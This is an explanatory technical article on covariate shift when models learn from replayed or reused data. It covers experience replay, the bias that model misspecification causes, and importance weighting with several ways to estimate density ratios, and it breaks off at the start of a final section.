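# Covariate shift in learning from replayed data

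## What covariate shift is and how reused data causes it

Covariate shift is a mismatch between the data a statistical model learns from and the data it is later used on. The distribution of the inputs, which statisticians call covariates, changes, while the way the output depends on the input stays the same. This can happen with any kind of data, but it is especially common in systems that learn by acting, because they often train on records of their own earlier behaviour.

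An engineer trains a model to predict a car's stopping distance from its speed, using records of city driving, mostly between 30 and 50 km/h. The engineer then uses the model on a motorway, where most cars travel at 100 to 130 km/h. The physics of braking is the same in both places, so the distribution of stopping distances at any given speed is also the same. Only the mix of speeds differs. A model that fits well at 40 km/h may be badly wrong at 120, and the city records contain too few fast cars to reveal the error.

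In symbols, let x be the input and y the output. The joint distribution gives the probability of each pair (x, y), and it splits into two factors:

q(x, y) = q(x) · q(y | x)

Here q(x) is how often each input occurs, and q(y | x), the conditional distribution, is how likely each output is once the input is known. The letter q stands for the old distribution, from which the data came, and p for the new distribution, on which the model must do well. (The literature also says "source" and "target", or "training" and "test".) Covariate shift is the case where

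q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x).

Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, credit this definition to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. They list robot control, spam filtering, brain-computer interfaces and econometrics among the fields where the problem is likely to arise. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected the definitions then in use and found that some contradicted each other, including one under which the conditional distribution does change. Their own definition keeps that distribution fixed and applies the term only where the input causes the output, as speed causes stopping distance in the car example.

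### Label shift and concept shift

In label shift, by contrast, the frequency of each output changes while the distribution of inputs given the output stays fixed: q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x | y) = p(x | y). This assumption suits medical diagnosis, where the disease (the output) causes the symptoms (the input). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia predictor trained in August and then used during an outbreak. With invented numbers, suppose 80 percent of patients with pneumonia cough and 10 percent of everyone else does. If 1 patient in 100 has pneumonia, about 7 percent of those who cough have it. If 10 in 100 have pneumonia, the figure is 47 percent. The disease causes the same symptoms, but p(y | x) has changed, so label shift normally violates the covariate shift condition that p(y | x) stays fixed. However, the textbook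 *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that label shift and covariate shift can both hold when the input determines the label with certainty.

In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outputs changes. If the car's tyres wear down while the mix of city speeds stays the same, every speed goes with a longer stopping distance. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term for cases where the inputs keep their old distribution, and they rank it the hardest kind of shift that researchers have tackled. When the inputs and the relation both change, they call the problem "impossible to solve". That seems fair if only the old outputs are available, but too pessimistic if someone can collect a few new ones.

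These definitions don't specify what causes a shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues discuss one cause, biased selection, using an example from credit scoring. When a bank's existing model rejects applicants, the bank never learns whether they would have repaid, so it has to train its next model without them. The old decision rule has determined which data exist, and this happens all the time in reinforcement learning, by design.

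### Policies, rollouts and the replay buffer

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step a program, called the agent, observes a situation (the state) and takes an action. It then receives a number (the reward), and the state changes. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. A recorded run of a policy, such as a complete game, is called a rollout or trajectory. The aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over a run. The same terms apply to language models. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt and the text generated so far as the state and the next token as the action.

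On-policy methods train only on data from the current policy, so when the policy changes, the agent discards the old data and gathers more. Off-policy methods train on data from another policy or an older version of the same one. The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy. Many off-policy methods keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they sample repeatedly during training.

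The buffer goes back to *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992), which named the technique experience replay. Lin's agent lived in a simulated grid of 25 by 25 cells and had to find 15 pieces of food while avoiding four enemies. The basic algorithms of the time adjusted their networks once for each experience and then discarded it. Lin thought this wasteful, since some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage the agent, are harmful to repeat. So the program stored each step as a state, an action, the next state and a reward. After every play, it replayed between 4 and 12 of the last 100 plays, with a strong preference for recent ones. Replay made learning significantly faster, but in the easier of Lin's two studies it made no significant difference to the level the agents had reached after 300 plays.

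Speed matters most where each new trial is expensive, as on a physical robot. Hachiya, Akiyama and Sugiyama make this argument in *Efficient Sample Reuse by Covariate Shift Adaptation in Value Function Approximation* against discarding all earlier samples whenever the policy changes. Safety is another reason to reuse data. In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill aim to predict a policy's performance from historical data, because deploying a bad policy can be dangerous or costly. For example, testing a bad drug-dosing rule on patients could harm them.

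Replay reached a much wider audience with the deep Q-network, or DQN. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on seven Atari video games from raw pixels. It beat all earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three. DQN uses Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state if the agent plays as well as possible afterward. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The buffer held the latest one million frames out of ten million, and each update used 32 stored steps drawn at random, so one step could be used in many updates. Random drawing also helped because consecutive moments of a game are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order learns little from each. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, describe a later version that outperformed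 previous machine learning methods on 43 of 49 games, and report that its performance deteriorated severely when replay was switched off.

### The loop from policy to data to policy

Replay produces covariate shift in four steps.

1. The agent follows its current policy, and the actions it takes determine which states enter the record.
2. The training procedure uses that record to change the policy.
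3. Under the changed policy the agent acts differently and so reaches other states.
4. The buffer still holds the states from step 1, and the next update draws on them.

Mnih and colleagues give a simple example. If moving left currently looks best, the new samples come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen. If an update then makes moving right look best, the samples switch sides too. This is a hazard for an on-policy learner because each update changes the data for the next one, and the network can get stuck or even diverge. A replay buffer makes these shifts more gradual by averaging over many past policies, but its data is always somewhat out of date. After the switch to the right, left-hand scenes keep appearing in the training batches until newer ones replace them.

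Stored data can be more out of date than the change in the policy at any one point suggests, because differences compound along a rollout. Suppose an agent in a maze must turn right at five forks in a row to reach a certain room. The old policy turns right with probability 0.5 at each fork, so it reaches the room in about 3 percent of runs. The new policy turns right with probability 0.9 and reaches it in 59 percent. The chance of a right turn less than doubled at each fork, yet the agent now usually ends up in a room that hardly appears in the stored data.

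Early in training, the DQN experiments had a large gap between the behavior that filled the buffer and the agent's current behavior. The agent's probability of taking a random action fell linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. When the buffer first filled up, the stored moves had been chosen at random with an average probability of 55 percent, while the agent was by then moving at random only 10 percent of the time.

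Whether this counts as covariate shift in the strict sense depends on the choice of input and output. Let x be a state together with an action, and let y be the reward and the next state. The old distribution q is a blend of the situations that arose under every policy with records still in the buffer, and the new distribution p is the situations that arise under the current policy. The policy affects how often each x occurs, but a given button press in a given state leads to the same distribution of rewards and next states whichever policy chose it. So q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y | x) equals p(y | x), and the input causes the output, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues require.

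If the input is the state alone and the output is future reward, the problem no longer fits the definition of covariate shift. A change of policy can then produce a concept shift, because the value of a state depends on what the agent does from there. Lin describes an agent whose current policy picks a very good action in some state. When the agent replays a few old records in which it picked a very bad action there, its estimate of the state's value falls, even though it would no longer make that mistake.

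Lin's remedy was to replay only actions that the current policy would still take with some minimum probability. The algorithm that valued states was sensitive to this threshold and did best at roughly 0.2. Q-learning, which values state-action pairs, did about equally well at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and did badly only when Lin removed the threshold. This difference is about what one would expect if replay changed the relation between inputs and targets for the first algorithm but mainly changed the mix of inputs for Q-learning. Even Q-learning had some trouble because a neural network shares its parameters across states, so heavy training on bad actions distorts its estimates elsewhere. Lin notes that a lookup table would not have this problem.

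Hachiya, Peters and Sugiyama (2009) later made the link to statistics explicit. They treat estimating long-run reward from another policy's data as a covariate shift problem and correct for the shift with importance weights (ratios of new to old probability).

### When replayed data do not fit the definition

Lin attached a condition to experience replay: the laws that govern the agent's environment should not change, or at least not rapidly, since otherwise old experiences may become irrelevant or even harmful. This is the requirement that q(y | x) = p(y | x), put in words. No reweighting of inputs can make up for its failure. Give every old example the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and the old joint distribution becomes

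w(x) · q(x) · q(y | x) = p(x) · q(y | x).

Weighting the stored data by input corrects the input frequencies, but the outputs are still the old ones. Suppose a door used to open on 80 percent of attempts and now opens on 20 percent. Weighting can make the stored attempts count for more or less in training, but 80 percent of them will still show the door opening.

The door and a robot with a worn joint are both cases of a changed environment. Labels can also change. If human raters provide the reward and their employer rewrites the guidelines, the same behaviour earns a different score. This may be the easiest case to repair, since the stored inputs are still usable and someone can score them again under the new guidelines.

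Other agents are harder to deal with. For a single learner, they are part of the environment, so Lin's condition applies to them too. The enemies in Lin's grid moved partly at random and tended to move towards the agent, more strongly the closer it was. That rule never changed, so a record of an escape remained a good guide to escaping. If the enemies had also been learning, the same step from the same position could have had a different result a thousand plays later, and the buffer would have been full of escapes that no longer worked.

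Less obviously, the conditional distribution can also change when the world, the labels and the other agents all stay the same. In discussing the limits of these methods, Lin mentions a robot that has to open a box, put an object in it and close it. If the robot goes only by what it currently sees, it cannot tell whether a closed box is full. Suppose that under the old policy it always filled the box before closing it, so that in the buffer a closed box nearly always means a finished job. If under a newer policy the robot sometimes closes the box too early, the conditional distribution changes, because x leaves out something that the robot's earlier actions affect. A fuller record of the input helps up to a point. Mnih and colleagues gave their network the last four frames of the game at each step, which is enough to show which way a ball is moving but would not help with a box that the robot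 closed a minute ago.

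## When old data bias a fitted model and when they do not

Whether a mismatch between old and new inputs biases a fitted model depends a lot on the model family, the set of relations that the fitting procedure can choose from, such as all straight lines. Statisticians call a model well specified, or correct, if its family contains the true relation between input and output, and misspecified if it doesn't.

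Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which also supplied the definition of covariate shift, works out the consequences for maximum likelihood. This standard fitting method picks the parameters that make the recorded outputs most probable. (For a straight line with normally distributed noise, it is ordinary least squares.) If the model is misspecified, ordinary maximum likelihood with unlimited old data picks the member of the family that is best for the old inputs, which is generally not the best one for the new inputs. Weighting each example by p(x)/q(x) picks the one that is best for the new inputs. If the model is correct and the old inputs cover the new ones, both ordinary and weighted fitting converge to the truth, but weighting adds variance, so equal weights are the best choice in large samples.

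### A straight line through a curve

Let x be 0, 1 or 2, let y be exactly x², and fit a straight line by least squares.

| x | y | Old probability | New probability | Line fitted to old data | Best line for new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | -0.13 | -0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.20 | 3.87 |

Under the old probabilities, x has mean 0.5 and variance 0.45, y has mean 0.7, and their covariance is 0.75. The slope is therefore 0.75/0.45 = 1.67, and the intercept is 0.7 - 1.67 × 0.5 = -0.13. The line's error is 0.13 at x = 0, 0.53 at x = 1 and 0.80 at x = 2. Its mean squared error is 0.16 under the old probabilities. This rises to 0.47 under the new probabilities because x = 2, where the error is largest, is six times as likely.

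The same calculation with the new probabilities gives an intercept of -0.80 and a slope of 2.33. That line has an error of 0.16 on the new data and 0.47 on the old. Each line's largest error is at the value that was rare in the data used to fit it.

These are the results for unlimited data, so collecting more old examples would not help. The usual precaution of testing the model on old examples held back from training would not help either, because the result would also be 0.16.

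Regression textbooks usually treat the distribution of the inputs as a side issue. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains that this is dangerous because the best-fitting line depends on where the inputs fall when the true relation is curved, though not when it is straight. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines misspecification as this dependence. It also suggests checking whether weighted and unweighted fits to plenty of data differ by more than noise can explain. If they do, the model is probably misspecified.

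### Why a correct model escapes the bias

If we fit parabolas, a + bx + cx², instead of lines, the family contains the true function (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1), which has zero error at every x. This parabola therefore minimizes the average error however often each x occurs, and it is the only one that does so as long as all three values of x appear in the data.

For noisy outputs, Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, compare the expected loss of any parameter value with that of the true one at each x. The difference is a KL divergence, an average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities, which is never negative. The true parameter therefore has the lowest expected loss at every x, and so also on average, whatever the input frequencies. A misspecified model has no parameter value that is best at every x, so fitting it means trading errors at one x against errors at another, weighted by the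 input frequencies.

Feng and Tian add the condition that the old data must be sufficient to determine the parameter. If every old x were 1, any line through the average output at that point would fit equally well, so even a correct model would not help predict the output at x = 2.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, worked out how much error remains with a finite number of examples, n. They assume a correct model with a fixed number of parameters, d. They also assume that averages over the sample settle down at the usual rate, that the loss has a bounded third derivative, and that the training loss has a single minimum. Then, once n is large enough, ordinary maximum likelihood has an excess error on the new data of at most

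c · Tr(I_new · I_old⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 - 2δ, where c is a constant. The Fisher information matrix I_old measures how precisely the old inputs determine each parameter, and I_new measures how much a mistake in each parameter costs on the new inputs. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal of the product. The sum is large when the new inputs depend heavily on parameters that the old ones barely determine. Under similar conditions, Ge and colleagues also proved that no algorithm of any kind can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

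If the three x values and their probabilities stay the same but the true relation is a straight line plus noise of variance 1, the trace is 4.2, and in large samples the mean squared error on new data exceeds the noise by about 4.2/n. Had the data come from the new distribution, the excess would have been 2/n, so the shift roughly doubles the number of examples needed for the same accuracy. There is no bias here for importance weights to remove, and using them raises the excess to 6.2/n.

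Most real cases lie between a correct model and a badly wrong one. Suppose the true function is the line plus a small curve, 0.1x². The unweighted fit then has an extra error of about 0.003 on the new data, which more examples would not reduce. Weighting would remove this error, but with fewer than about 600 examples it adds more error through variance than it removes. Shimodaira likewise found that at moderate sample sizes the best weights lie between equal weights and the full ratio.

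A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) proved that every such power leads to the same fit in the limit if the linear model is correct, but that the limit can depend on the power if the model is misspecified. In the example with y = x², a power of one half would give an error of 0.22 on the new data, compared with 0.47 without weights and 0.16 with full weights.

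### Too simple a model, too few examples, or none

A high error on new data can have three quite different causes, and they call for different remedies.

In the example, the gap between 0.47 and 0.16 arises because the model is too simple. Adding more old data does not close the gap, but weighting the old data or using a richer model family does.

Even a correct model can have a larger error when few old examples lie where the new distribution is concentrated. When the parabola is fitted to noisy outputs, again with variance 1, its prediction at x = 2 depends only on the tenth of the old examples found there, although 60 percent of the new cases have that value. The excess error is about 7.2/n, compared with 3/n for the same amount of data from the new distribution. Weighting the examples by x doesn't change the fit, because the parabola can pass through the average output at each of the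 three values whatever the weights. Doubling the number of old examples does halve the excess error.

If x = 2 never occurs in the old data, there is no overlap at that point, and neither remedy works. Every parabola of the form x + c·x(x - 1) fits the old data perfectly and predicts 2 + 2c at x = 2, which can be any number. The line y = x also has zero error on the old data, but its error on the new data is 2.4. Weighting cannot fix this, because the old data contain no example at x = 2 to weight.

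If a model is correct and rigid, it can sometimes be learned from old inputs that don't overlap with the new ones. If the truth is a line, examples at 0 and 1 determine its value at 2. Ge and colleagues give an example using logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outputs. The old inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, and the new inputs lie on the same sphere after it has moved a distance r in a direction that doesn't affect the true label probabilities. The two surfaces meet at most in a ring that has probability zero under both distributions, so importance weights don't exist. Unweighted maximum likelihood still works, with an error that grows in proportion to d + r² and shrinks as the number of old examples, n, increases.

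That guarantee applies only once the sample size passes a threshold proportional to d⁴(1 + r⁶), which is on the order of ten billion examples for d = 10 and r = 10. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may be higher than necessary. The more serious restriction is that the logistic form must hold exactly in a region where there are no data to check it.

### What changes when the model is flexible

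Ge and colleagues' result covers models with a fixed number of parameters. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) studied kernel ridge regression in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*. This method picks a curve from a very rich family by balancing its squared error on the data against a penalty for roughness. Ma and colleagues assume that the family contains the true curve and that p(x)/q(x) never exceeds a bound B. With a well-chosen penalty, the unweighted fit then comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate of learning. The best penalty shrinks as B grows. This makes sense because a penalty that smooths away detail in a rarely visited region adds little error on the old data and possibly a lot on the new.

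However, a correct family does not protect every unweighted method from covariate shift. Ma and colleagues also examined plain least squares over the smallest set of smooth curves that contains the truth. This does as well as the penalised method when there is no covariate shift, but can do strictly worse when there is. When the ratio p(x)/q(x) has no upper bound but has a finite second moment, their near-optimal method uses weights capped at a maximum value.

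That left the case of a flexible but misspecified model, which Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, took up. They allow any weighting function, including equal weights, and treat it as aiming at some input distribution p′. Equal weights aim at q, and the correct weights aim at p. Their main theorem needs a few assumptions:

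- The outputs are bounded.
- The family contains a unique best approximation to the truth under p, and another under p′, and the one under p′ is smooth enough.
- The weights do not have too heavy a tail, and p does not differ too much from p′.
- The effective complexity of the family grows at a limited rate as the penalty shrinks.

The error, measured as the distance between the fitted curve and the best approximation under p, is then at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving the second, which is the distance between the two best approximations. In the three-value example, the two lines differ by 0.67 at x = 0 and x = 2 and agree at x = 1. Their mean squared distance under the new probabilities is 0.31, which equals the difference between 0.47 and 0.16.

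If the family contains the truth, both best approximations are the truth and the permanent term vanishes, which agrees with Ma and colleagues. Gogolashvili and colleagues add that the term also vanishes for "universal" families, which can approximate any reasonable function as closely as desired. This adds little because, as they point out, if a universal family contains a best approximation, that approximation is the truth, so the model was already correct.

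The harder case is when the true function lies outside the model family, but functions in the family can approximate it arbitrarily closely. Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, proved that weighted fits can still converge to it, at a rate that depends on how irregular the true function is and how heavy-tailed the weights are. Their theorems are about weighted fits, so they don't establish whether an unweighted fit would do just as well.

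### Are large models correct enough?

Ge and colleagues argue that it is increasingly realistic to assume a correctly specified model, because modern models have enough parameters to closely approximate nearly any true relation. If so, misspecification would mostly be a concern for simple models, such as straight-line fits. Gogolashvili and colleagues partly agree, in that extra parameters should bring a model closer to being correctly specified.

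Old data can bias a fitted model when the model family is only almost correct. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) considered a family with a member within ε of the truth at every x, and assumed that the ratio p(x)/q(x) of the new data's density to the old data's is at most C. They proved that ordinary least squares can have a squared error of almost C·ε² on the new data, even with unlimited old data.

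For example, suppose a model family has only two members. One is off by 0.05 everywhere, so its squared error is 0.0025 on any data. The other is exactly right on 99 percent of the old inputs and off by slightly less than 0.5 on the remaining 1 percent, so its squared error on the old data is slightly below 0.0025. Least squares on the old data therefore picks the second. If all the new inputs fall in that 1 percent, C is 100 and the second model's squared error is almost 0.25, while the first model's would still be 0.0025.

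This is a worst case, built for the proof. In the three-value example C is 6, which would allow the old line's error to rise from 0.16 to 0.96, but it rose only to 0.47. A better approximation also helps, since reducing ε by a factor of ten reduces C·ε² by a factor of a hundred. So the reply holds when the ratios are moderate, but in reused data they may not be. The room at the end of the five forks in the maze already had a ratio of 19. Amortila and colleagues instead propose a method that compares candidate models only on inputs where their predictions clearly disagree. Its error in the limit is proportional to ε² with no factor of C, and it needs no knowledge of the new distribution.

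Ge and colleagues' theorem is also hard to apply to large neural networks. It assumes a training loss with a single minimum and an invertible information matrix. A neural network's loss normally has many equivalent minima, because swapping two hidden units leaves the network's predictions unchanged. If the network has more parameters than the data can determine, its information matrix is not invertible. Large networks may well cope with covariate shift, but the theorem does not establish that they do. Ge and colleagues list relaxing its assumptions as future work.

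A model family that can fit the true curve in principle may still fit it poorly with a finite sample. Gogolashvili and colleagues ran a small simulation with a Gaussian kernel, which gives a universal family, and centred the old inputs on 0 and the new ones on 1.5. The best unweighted fit was slightly better than the best weighted one when the true curve was smooth, but weighting helped when the curve was close to a step from 0 to 1.

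The most direct evidence from language models is about limited capacity. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, 2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies of 320,000 people. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about these people when the biographies made up 25 percent of the mix or less, and its accuracy climbed steadily only above 30 percent. At 20 percent, accuracy was near zero even after the model had trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

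Suppose that users ask only about the people in the biographies. If biographies make up 20 percent of the training data, this shift has a density ratio of only 5, with full overlap and plenty of examples. The model still fails, because its capacity is limited and it can lower its training loss more by using that capacity for web text. Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. They got models to memorise more biographies by training on a random subset of them, so that each one appeared more often.

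The critical share falls as models grow, following a power law. But Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the shares that matter in practice can be far smaller than 20 percent. Wikipedia, for example, makes up less than 0.1 percent of the tokens in the training data of OLMo 2, a recent family of language models.

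## Weighting old examples by a probability ratio

Importance weighting uses only old examples to estimate how well a model would do on new data. It multiplies the loss on each old example by the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p is the new input distribution and q is the old one, so inputs that are more common in the new data than in the old count for more. The method comes from importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another.

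Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss of a model f on one example, such as its squared error. The weighted average loss under the old distribution is

Σ q(x) · q(y | x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · ℓ(f(x), y),

where the sum runs over all pairs (x, y), or becomes an integral if they are continuous. The two q(x) terms cancel. Under covariate shift q(y | x) equals p(y | x), so what remains is the sum of p(x) · p(y | x) · ℓ(f(x), y), which is the average loss under the new distribution. In short,

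E_q[w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y)] = E_p[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where E_q and E_p stand for averages under q and p. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the same derivation and describe uses of weighting well beyond covariate shift, such as choosing which examples to label.

The cancellation works only if q(x) is above zero wherever p(x) is, a condition called overlap. In the three-value example, if x = 2 never occurred in the old data, the weighted average would leave out 60 percent of the new cases, however large their errors. The average weight under q would be 0.4 instead of 1. Someone who knows the exact ratio could detect the gap from this average, but several methods for estimating the ratio hide it by forcing the weights to average about 1.

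### The weighted training objective

With n old examples, weighted training picks the model that minimises

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

In the three-value example the weights are 1/6, 1 and 6.

| x | Old probability | Weight | Old probability × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 |

The last column is the new distribution, so weighted least squares on unlimited old data gives the best line for the new data, which has an intercept of -0.80 and a slope of 2.33. In a typical sample of ten old examples, the one example at x = 2 has 60 percent of the total weight.

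For a fixed model, meaning one chosen without using these examples, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data. It is no longer unbiased after training, because training favours models that happen to score well on the sample. Even for a fixed model, unbiasedness describes only the average over many samples. About 35 percent of samples of ten contain no example at x = 2, and these give estimates far below the old line's loss on new data. Other samples give estimates that are too high, which balances the average. Kimura and Hino cite experiments from 2016 in which weighted estimates were consistently too low.

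A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

Σ w(xᵢ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ).

This self-normalised version helps because the sum of the weights varies from sample to sample. If five of ten examples fall at x = 0, three at x = 1 and two at x = 2, the weights add up to 15.8. For a model with a loss of 1 on every example, the first formula gives an estimate of 1.58 and the second gives 1. The second formula also works when the weights are known only up to a constant factor.

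Self-normalising introduces a small bias, because the estimate becomes a ratio of two random quantities. The lecture slides *Importance Sampling* note that the bias vanishes as the sample grows. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the random error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For the old line, whose true error on new data is 0.47, the self-normalised estimate from 100 old examples is too low by about 0.005 on average and has a standard deviation of about 0.03. The ordinary weighted estimate has no bias but a standard deviation of about 0.11.

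When training on a fixed set of examples, dividing by the sum of the weights usually makes no difference, because it rescales the objective without moving its minimum. The exception is when the objective also includes a penalty term. Weighting is not always safe with or without this division, and Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can have infinite variance.

### Choosing between models

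Cross-validation, the standard way to choose between models, trains on part of the data, measures the error on the rest, and repeats this with different splits. Under covariate shift it estimates the error on the old data, so it can rank models in the wrong order for the new data. In the three-value example, ordinary cross-validation would favour the line fitted to the old data over the line that is best for the new data.

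Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed multiplying each validation error by w(x). They proved that if each round holds out a single example, the average weighted error is an unbiased estimate of the new-data error of a model trained on n - 1 examples. The identity applies because the held-out example isn't used to train the model, so the model can be treated as fixed. The result holds for any loss, model and training method, provided the weights are correct.

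In one test, they fitted straight lines to 150 noisy points from a wavy curve. The old inputs were centred on 1 and the new ones on 2, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.25. They weighted each old point by its probability ratio raised to a power between 0 and 1, and chose the power by cross-validation. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average error on new data was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with weighted cross-validation. Choosing the power by the test error itself would have given 0.069. Ordinary cross-validation did badly because it selects for low error on the old data, which an unweighted fit achieves.

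Results on real data were much weaker. Sugiyama and colleagues used 14 sets of brain recordings from five people to train and test classifiers that identified which of two movements a person intended. The signals drift between the training session and later use. Weighted training with weighted cross-validation beat the unweighted classifier on five sets, lost on one and tied on eight. It beat weighted training with ordinary cross-validation on only three sets, each time by one or two recordings out of 112.

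Sugiyama and colleagues (2008) respond to the argument that a flexible enough model needs no weights by pointing out that an overly complex model has a large variance, so the right complexity still has to be chosen. Ordinary cross-validation, the usual tool for this, is biased under covariate shift, so choosing the model may require weighted cross-validation even if the final fit doesn't need weights.

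### When the old probabilities are on record

In reinforcement learning, x is a state s together with an action a. The weight then splits into two factors:

w(s, a) = [p(s)/q(s)] · [new policy's probability of a in s / old policy's probability of a in s].

If the policy doesn't affect which states arise, the first factor is 1. This is roughly true when a language model answers unrelated questions from users. If the old policy answered "yes" to a question with probability 0.2 and the new one does with probability 0.5, a stored "yes" gets a weight of 2.5. The system can calculate this weight without estimating anything if it stored the old probability when it took the action, because it can run the current policy on the stored state to get the new probability. But if the old policy always took the same action in a given state, no weighting can show how other actions would have turned out.

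When earlier actions affect later states, as in the maze with five forks, the first factor is no longer 1, and the calculation has to include the earlier choices too.

The same weighting can correct for a known selection rule. Kimura and Hino give the weight as the overall selection rate divided by the selection rate at x. Suppose a bank approves 40 percent of applicants, but only 10 percent of those with low incomes. Each approved low-income applicant then gets a weight of 4 when the bank trains a model for all applicants. This works only if approval depends only on the recorded inputs, and it can't help with groups that the bank never approves.

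### Estimating the ratio from two sets of inputs

Often nobody recorded the old probabilities, for instance because the behaviour policy was a person. We then have to estimate the ratio from a sample of old inputs (x₁, x₂, …) and a sample of new inputs (x′₁, x′₂, …). We don't need the outputs. Let n_old and n_new be the sample sizes and ŵ the estimated ratio.

The ratio can be estimated by estimating p and q separately and dividing p by q, but densities are hard to estimate when the inputs have many dimensions. Sugiyama and colleagues noted in a 2008 paper that, for a standard estimator, the number of samples needed for the same quality grows exponentially with the dimension. Dividing makes the errors worse, because where q is small, a slight error in it changes the ratio a great deal. Most later methods therefore estimate the ratio directly.

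Kernel mean matching looks for weights that make the old sample resemble the new one. Matching only the average of x isn't enough. In the three-value example, weights of 5/12, 0 and 7.5 also give x the correct mean of 1.5, but they remove x = 1 altogether. Matching the average of x² as well rules them out. For general inputs, no finite list of averages is sure to suffice, so the method places a smooth bump K(x, ·), usually a Gaussian, on every input and matches the resulting surfaces. It minimises

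‖ (1/n_old) Σ wᵢ · K(xᵢ, ·) - (1/n_new) Σ K(x′ⱼ, ·) ‖²

with each weight between 0 and a maximum B, and with an average weight close to 1. The double bars denote a distance between functions that is defined by the kernel K. The result depends on the width of the bumps, and the method provides no good way to choose it. It produces weights only for the old inputs in the sample, so there is no function to test on other inputs. Weighted cross-validation can't settle the matter either, because it needs the weights in advance.

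The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP, was designed to fix this. It models ŵ as a sum of bumps with non-negative coefficients, so that ŵ(x) · q(x) is an estimate of p(x), and it minimises the KL divergence from p to that estimate. Only one part of the divergence depends on ŵ, so the task becomes to maximise

(1/n_new) Σ log ŵ(x′ⱼ), subject to (1/n_old) Σ ŵ(xᵢ) = 1.

The first expression is larger when ŵ is large at new inputs, and the constraint prevents ŵ from being large everywhere. Because ŵ is a function, a user can choose the bump width without using any labelled examples, by setting aside some new inputs and checking the average of log ŵ on them.

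Least-squares fitting minimises half the average squared error of the ratio, ½ · E_q[(ŵ(x) - w(x))²]. This looks impossible because w is unknown. But expanding the square leaves only one term that contains both functions, E_q[w(x) · ŵ(x)], and by the importance-weighting identity this equals E_p[ŵ(x)]. The objective is therefore, up to a constant,

(1/(2·n_old)) Σ ŵ(xᵢ)² - (1/n_new) Σ ŵ(x′ⱼ).

*A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation* (Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, 2009) gives a closed-form solution, without an iterative search. It also gives a formula for the leave-one-out score, so trying many settings takes little computation.

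The classifier method trains a model to tell new inputs from old ones. Let c(x) be its estimated probability that x is new. Training minimises the usual logistic loss, which is the average of -log c(x) over new inputs and -log(1 - c(x)) over old ones, pooled together. By Bayes' rule the odds c(x)/(1 - c(x)) estimate n_new · p(x) / (n_old · q(x)), so the weight is

ŵ(x) = (n_old/n_new) · c(x)/(1 - c(x)).

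Suppose there are 1,000 old and 200 new inputs in the three-value example. At x = 2 there are about 100 old and 120 new ones, so the odds that an input there is new are 1.2. Multiplying by 1,000/200 = 5 gives 6, the correct weight. Without this correction every weight would be five times too small, an error that cancels out in a self-normalised average but not in an ordinary one. The classifier's probabilities need to be accurate, not just on the correct side of one half, because raising c from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the weight about tenfold.

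### How well the estimates work

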